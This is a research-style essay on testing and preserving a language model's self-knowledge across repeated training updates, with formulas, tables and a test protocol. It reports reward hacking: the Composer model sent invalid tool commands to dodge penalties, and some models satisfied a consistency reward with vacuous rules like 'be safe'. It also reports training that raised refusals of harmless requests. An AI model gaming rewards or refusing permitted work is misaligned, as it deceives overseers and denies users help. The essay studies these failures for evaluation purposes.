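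Even a specific product name can cover more than one version of a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol just for chat in ChatGPT. A self-knowledge score for one version might not apply to another.

Composer's training is much closer to continual learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of fragments of text from people using the current checkpoint, converts their responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if the results are good. If these cycles ran back to back, Composer could go through more than 30 updates in a week. The paper describes tests for worse performance but none for mistaken self-reports.

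### What long runs do to a model

Whether a model keeps what it learned early can depend on how developers write the later updates. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another. When they trained each fact as one statement in two fixed formats, by the end the model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

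The researchers then tried varied training examples separately for one early fact and for ten later ones. Using them for the later facts raised accuracy on the early fact by 37.6 percentage points, while using them for the early fact itself made no clear difference. If self-knowledge behaves the same way, a developer might partly protect it by varying the wording of ordinary training data, but nobody has tested this.

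Forgotten facts also left traces. In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact it had learned, but a median of 69% of the rise in the fact's probability remained. A lost self-report might leave a similar trace, so a developer could check the probability of the correct report as well as the model's reply.

A model can also retain outdated knowledge after an update. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a Qwen3-8B system, including some that change only its prompt. Methods that trained the model to stay close to its earlier outputs added knowledge steadily but were poor at replacing outdated facts. The researchers call a failure to update "catastrophic memorizing", and an outdated self-report would be the same kind of failure.

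Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measured how far a run of updates moves a model's activations. Wu taught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion main weights, to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. The model also has a large built-in memory table, which it reads by looking up short sequences of text fragments. Wu wrote the updates in three different places and measured the drift on mathematics problems that no update had covered:

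drift = ‖h(after) − h(before)‖ / ‖h(before)‖

Here h is the set of final activations for the problems, and the bars measure its length.

| Where Wu wrote the updates | Drift after one task | Drift after seven | Maths accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (original model) | – | – | 55.5% | 79.7% |
| Memory table | 25% | 26% | 53.1% | 85.9% |
| A new adapter for each task, merged into the weights | 45% | 64% | 73.4% | 85.9% |
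| One adapter shared by all the tasks | 46% | 97% | 25.0% | 81.3% |

A drift of 97% doesn't mean the model lost 97% of its knowledge. The merged adapters moved the activations far more than the table did, yet maths accuracy rose. Much of the change in accuracy came from the answers' format, since the scoring program couldn't parse 96 of the 128 final answers from the shared-adapter model, compared with 56 from the original.

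Drift on the mathematics problems also poorly predicted what the model forgot about the languages. Forgetting correlated much more strongly with drift on each language's own questions (rank correlation 0.85). Developers could probably better predict whether self-reports will survive by tracking activations on the self-report questions rather than on general ones. Wu ran the tasks in only one order, with one random seed.

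None of these three studies set out to measure self-reports. Shihab's group measured calibration across six updates, but only from the models' probabilities. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tracked many kinds of behaviour through one or two rounds of training, including refusals, hedging and invented facts, but did not test self-prediction. Its results show how much a standard knowledge test can miss. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on such a test but 16.4% lower on tests in several languages.

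### A test to repeat after every update

A developer could follow self-knowledge through a run with methods that already exist:

1. Before the first update, choose a set of ordinary prompts and write a self-report question about each. Record the model's answers to both.
2. After every update, give the model the ordinary prompts again to find out what it does now.
3. In separate conversations, ask the same self-report questions, with the same wording and settings.
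4. Calculate the Self and Orig scores, then score the questions on which behaviour changed separately.
5. Give another model the same evidence about the updated model and have it predict the same behaviour. Also score the best constant answer.

The last step guards against updates that simply make behaviour easier to predict.

Over a long run, two scores may not be enough, because a report can describe a checkpoint that is neither the first nor the latest. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* records accuracy on every task after every update in a grid. A similar grid for self-knowledge would hold:

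M(i, j) = share of reports from checkpoint i that match behaviour at checkpoint j

M(i, i) is then the Self score, and M(i, 0) is the Orig score if Orig refers to the start of the run. Suppose the model's reports after the third update match its behaviour at checkpoints 0, 1, 2 and 3 on 81%, 92%, 84% and 78% of questions. The model is mostly describing itself as it was after the first update, but the Self score (78%) and the Orig score (81%) would hardly show this.

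Sampling makes a model's behaviour vary even when its weights stay the same. Running the ordinary prompts twice at each checkpoint would show how many apparent changes are due to chance. Repeating them occasionally on a fixed version of the model would also reveal changes in the surrounding software.

### How many questions the test needs

Guo's models explained their current behaviour correctly on about 88% of hint questions. Suppose an update reduces that score to 80%. If the developer asks different questions at the two checkpoints, the number needed at each is roughly:

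n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.88 × 0.12 + 0.80 × 0.20] / 0.08² ≈ 326

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two scores vary by chance. A slightly more exact formula gives 329, so the developer needs about 330 questions per checkpoint.

Reusing the same questions can reduce this number, because some are easier than others, and comparing each question with itself removes that difference. What matters is how many questions change from right to wrong (b) or from wrong to right (c):

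n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)²

If 10% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% change from wrong to right, the score still falls by 8 points, but about 140 questions are enough to detect the drop. If results at the two checkpoints were unrelated, 17.6% would change from right to wrong and 9.6% from wrong to right, and the formula would again give 326 questions. The smaller number therefore depends on the model getting mostly the same questions right at both checkpoints.

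Testing whether a model's self-reports change along with its behaviour may take more questions. In Guo's refusal task, reports matched current behaviour in 63% of the cases where the old and new explanations differed. Distinguishing 63% from the 50% expected by chance on yes-or-no questions takes about 114 questions on which the behaviour has changed. If an update changes a fifth of the answers, the developer needs about 570 questions to get those 114.

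Repeated testing creates two more problems. The first is that false alarms accumulate. With a 5% risk at each of twenty checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by twenty brings the overall risk back to about 5% but raises the number of questions needed from about 330 to about 620. The second is that comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it could miss a gradual decline. A loss of half a point per update would be too small to detect each time but would reach 8 points after sixteen updates, so the developer should also compare every score with the first.

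### Protecting refusals as a model for protecting self-knowledge

If the score falls, the developer has to repair the self-knowledge or prevent the loss next time. The closest tested parallel is work on helping models keep refusing harmful requests after further training. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, film reviews or code.

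The table gives results for Llama 2 7B after the mathematics training. For the last two columns, a tenth of the new data was harmful requests with harmful answers.

| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | Maths accuracy, clean data | Harmful answers, mixed data | Safe requests refused, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% | 1.3% |
| Replay stored examples and outputs (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% | 14.4% |
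| Block updates that conflict with stored examples (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% | Not reported |
| Penalise changes in activations (LwF) | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Penalise changes to important weights (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Merge the models' weights after training (MagMax) | 16.0% | 22.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

Several methods preserved refusals well, but accuracy was a few points lower. The LwF figures may be unreliable, because the published rates of harmful answers are identical for clean and mixed data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. Each experiment had only one round of new training, so the results don't show how well the methods work over a long run of updates.

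### Replaying old self-reports

DER worked best overall. It stores examples from the earlier training along with the scores, z, that the old model gave to each possible next word. Fine-tuning then minimises:

loss = loss on the new task + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

Here f(x) is the set of scores that the current model gives on the stored example x. The method needed little data. After training on mixed data, 2.3% of the answers to harmful requests were harmful with 250 stored examples (5% of the size of the new dataset), and 3.5% were harmful with 50.

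Mixing in self-prediction examples also reduced the loss of this skill in Binder's early tests. But an update may make an old self-report false, whereas refusing to help with a bomb remains correct. Replaying the false self-report would teach the model to give outdated reports.

Replay might therefore be enough for only part of a run. If each update reversed a random 5% of a model's yes-or-no answers, the original self-reports would match 72% of its behaviour after eight updates and 69% after nine. In Guo's threshold experiment, explanations followed current behaviour only when at least about 70% of the labels were correct, though a lower percentage might be enough in a run with ordinary training steps.

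### Limiting how far behaviour moves

A penalty on drift keeps old self-reports true for longer. In Guo's study, explanations mostly matched current behaviour only when such a penalty was in place. The penalty requires no stored self-reports, but it resists the changes that many updates are meant to make. Thede and colleagues found that general limits on change reduced forgetting only by giving up some of the gains from training.

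The choice of penalty also matters. EWC left harmful answers common after mathematics training and cut accuracy on code from 20.7% to 8.5%. LwF did much better at first, but its rate of harmful answers jumped from 2.7% to 55.6% when the share of harmful data rose from 10% to 20%. A method that works for small, harmless updates may therefore fail abruptly on a larger update or one with more harmful data.

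Writing updates into a memory table, as Wu did, is another way to limit drift. If an update changes none of the table rows that a prompt uses, the model's output for that prompt stays exactly the same. This could leave self-reports out of date, though Wu did not test for it. A question that quotes an ordinary prompt would use many of the same rows as that prompt, but a general question such as "Do you take risks?" might use none of the rows that changed. The model would then give its old self-description despite having a new habit.

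### Relabelling from current behaviour

The most direct way to avoid outdated labels is to measure the model's behaviour after each update and train it on the new results. For short answers, this mainly takes computing time, because the model supplies the correct answers itself. Broader questions cost more. Karvonen's group, for example, spent $1 to $2 on each case.

Cursor has a related reason to work quickly. Jackson and colleagues want to train on data from the same checkpoint, or nearly the same one, because older data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If a model changes every five hours and a developer takes longer than that to relabel its self-reports, the new labels will always describe an earlier checkpoint.

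Training on the new labels can itself change behaviour, the fixed-point problem Blandfort and Pawar described. The developer should therefore measure behaviour again after relabelling and score the final reports against that measurement. Relabelling only at the end of a run would take less work, but users would get less reliable self-reports until then.

### Training statements and conduct to agree

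Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, reward a model when its statements about itself fit what it does. The training can change the statements, the behaviour or both:

loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

With λ = 0, the model produces several explanations, which are scored on how well they predict the model's usual answer to a request. Training makes the higher-scoring explanations more likely. With λ = 1, the model produces several answers, and training favours those that fit its usual explanation. The explanation and the answer come from separate conversations.

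Pres and colleagues first taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. They told the model the chances for 50 of the coins, then used explanation training on 40 others. The match between the model's stated chances and its own flips rose from R² = −0.23 to 0.65 on those 40 coins, and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the 10 held out. R² is 1 for a perfect match and below zero when the stated chances do worse than always giving the average.

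This training took its correct answers from the current model's own flips, so it relabelled the data as it went. On the held-out coins, it did about as well as training on the true chances, which gave an R² of 0.62.

In the second experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote rules for handling sensitive requests, and a panel of model judges decided whether its responses followed them. To find out whether the rules were useful to an outsider, the researchers had Google's Gemini predict which of 400 borderline requests Llama would refuse:

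gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is the fraction by which the rule reduces Gemini's error rate. If Gemini is right 60% of the time without the rule and 92% with it, the gain is 0.8. A negative gain means the rule made Gemini less accurate. Explanation training raised the gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Gemini also wrote new requests that Llama should refuse according to its rules, and the share Llama refused rose from 36% to 92%.

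Behaviour training cut successful attacks on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The gain in predictability was negative, at −0.29, even though the judges found Llama's answers more consistent with its rules. Training both sides gave a gain of 0.66, and 3.5% of attacks succeeded.

Behaviour training can raise the Self score without teaching the model anything about itself, so a developer checking self-knowledge should be wary of it. If an update makes a model help with fraud while it still claims to refuse, behaviour training might helpfully restore the refusals. But if the update produces a harmful self-description, the same training could make the behaviour match it. Comparing behaviour before and after the consistency training would show whether the behaviour or the self-description had changed.

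Models can also satisfy the reward in useless ways. Many converged on the rule "be safe", which fits almost any answer, and a model that says it refuses everything and then does so is perfectly consistent. Pres and colleagues reduced these problems by asking for specific conditions and penalising needless refusals. Qwen3-8B also complied so readily that its training data contained too few refusals for its rules to explain. The researchers did not train the models on anything else afterwards, so they don't know how long the models' stated rules would keep matching their behaviour.

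### Keeping the test out of the training

Whenever developers use self-report data to repair a model's self-knowledge, they will be tempted to train on the questions that revealed the problem. A model could memorise the answers to 330 questions and score 100% on them without being able to predict its behaviour on any others.

Held-out questions prevent this if they differ enough from the training questions. Rewording the training questions is not enough, since Blandfort and Pawar found that training on one kind of self-knowledge question did little to improve answers to other kinds. Pres and colleagues held out two whole categories of request, hate speech and vulnerable audiences. Their results also show that it is useful to have a judge that was not used in training, because the training judges approved of rules that misled Gemini.

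A self-report test used in training should also count refusals and unreadable replies as wrong. If the test ignored them, the model could learn to give them when it was likely to answer incorrectly. Something similar happened with Composer. At one stage, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to its tools, and Composer learned to avoid a penalty by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

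Questions that the model never trains on still lose some of their value if the developer uses them to decide when to stop retraining. If the pass mark is 84% on 330 questions, a model that is right 80% of the time has about a 3% chance of passing. If the developer retrains it ten times without improving it, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is more than a quarter. Testing the version chosen for release on a separate set of questions, used only once, would catch most of the versions that passed by luck.
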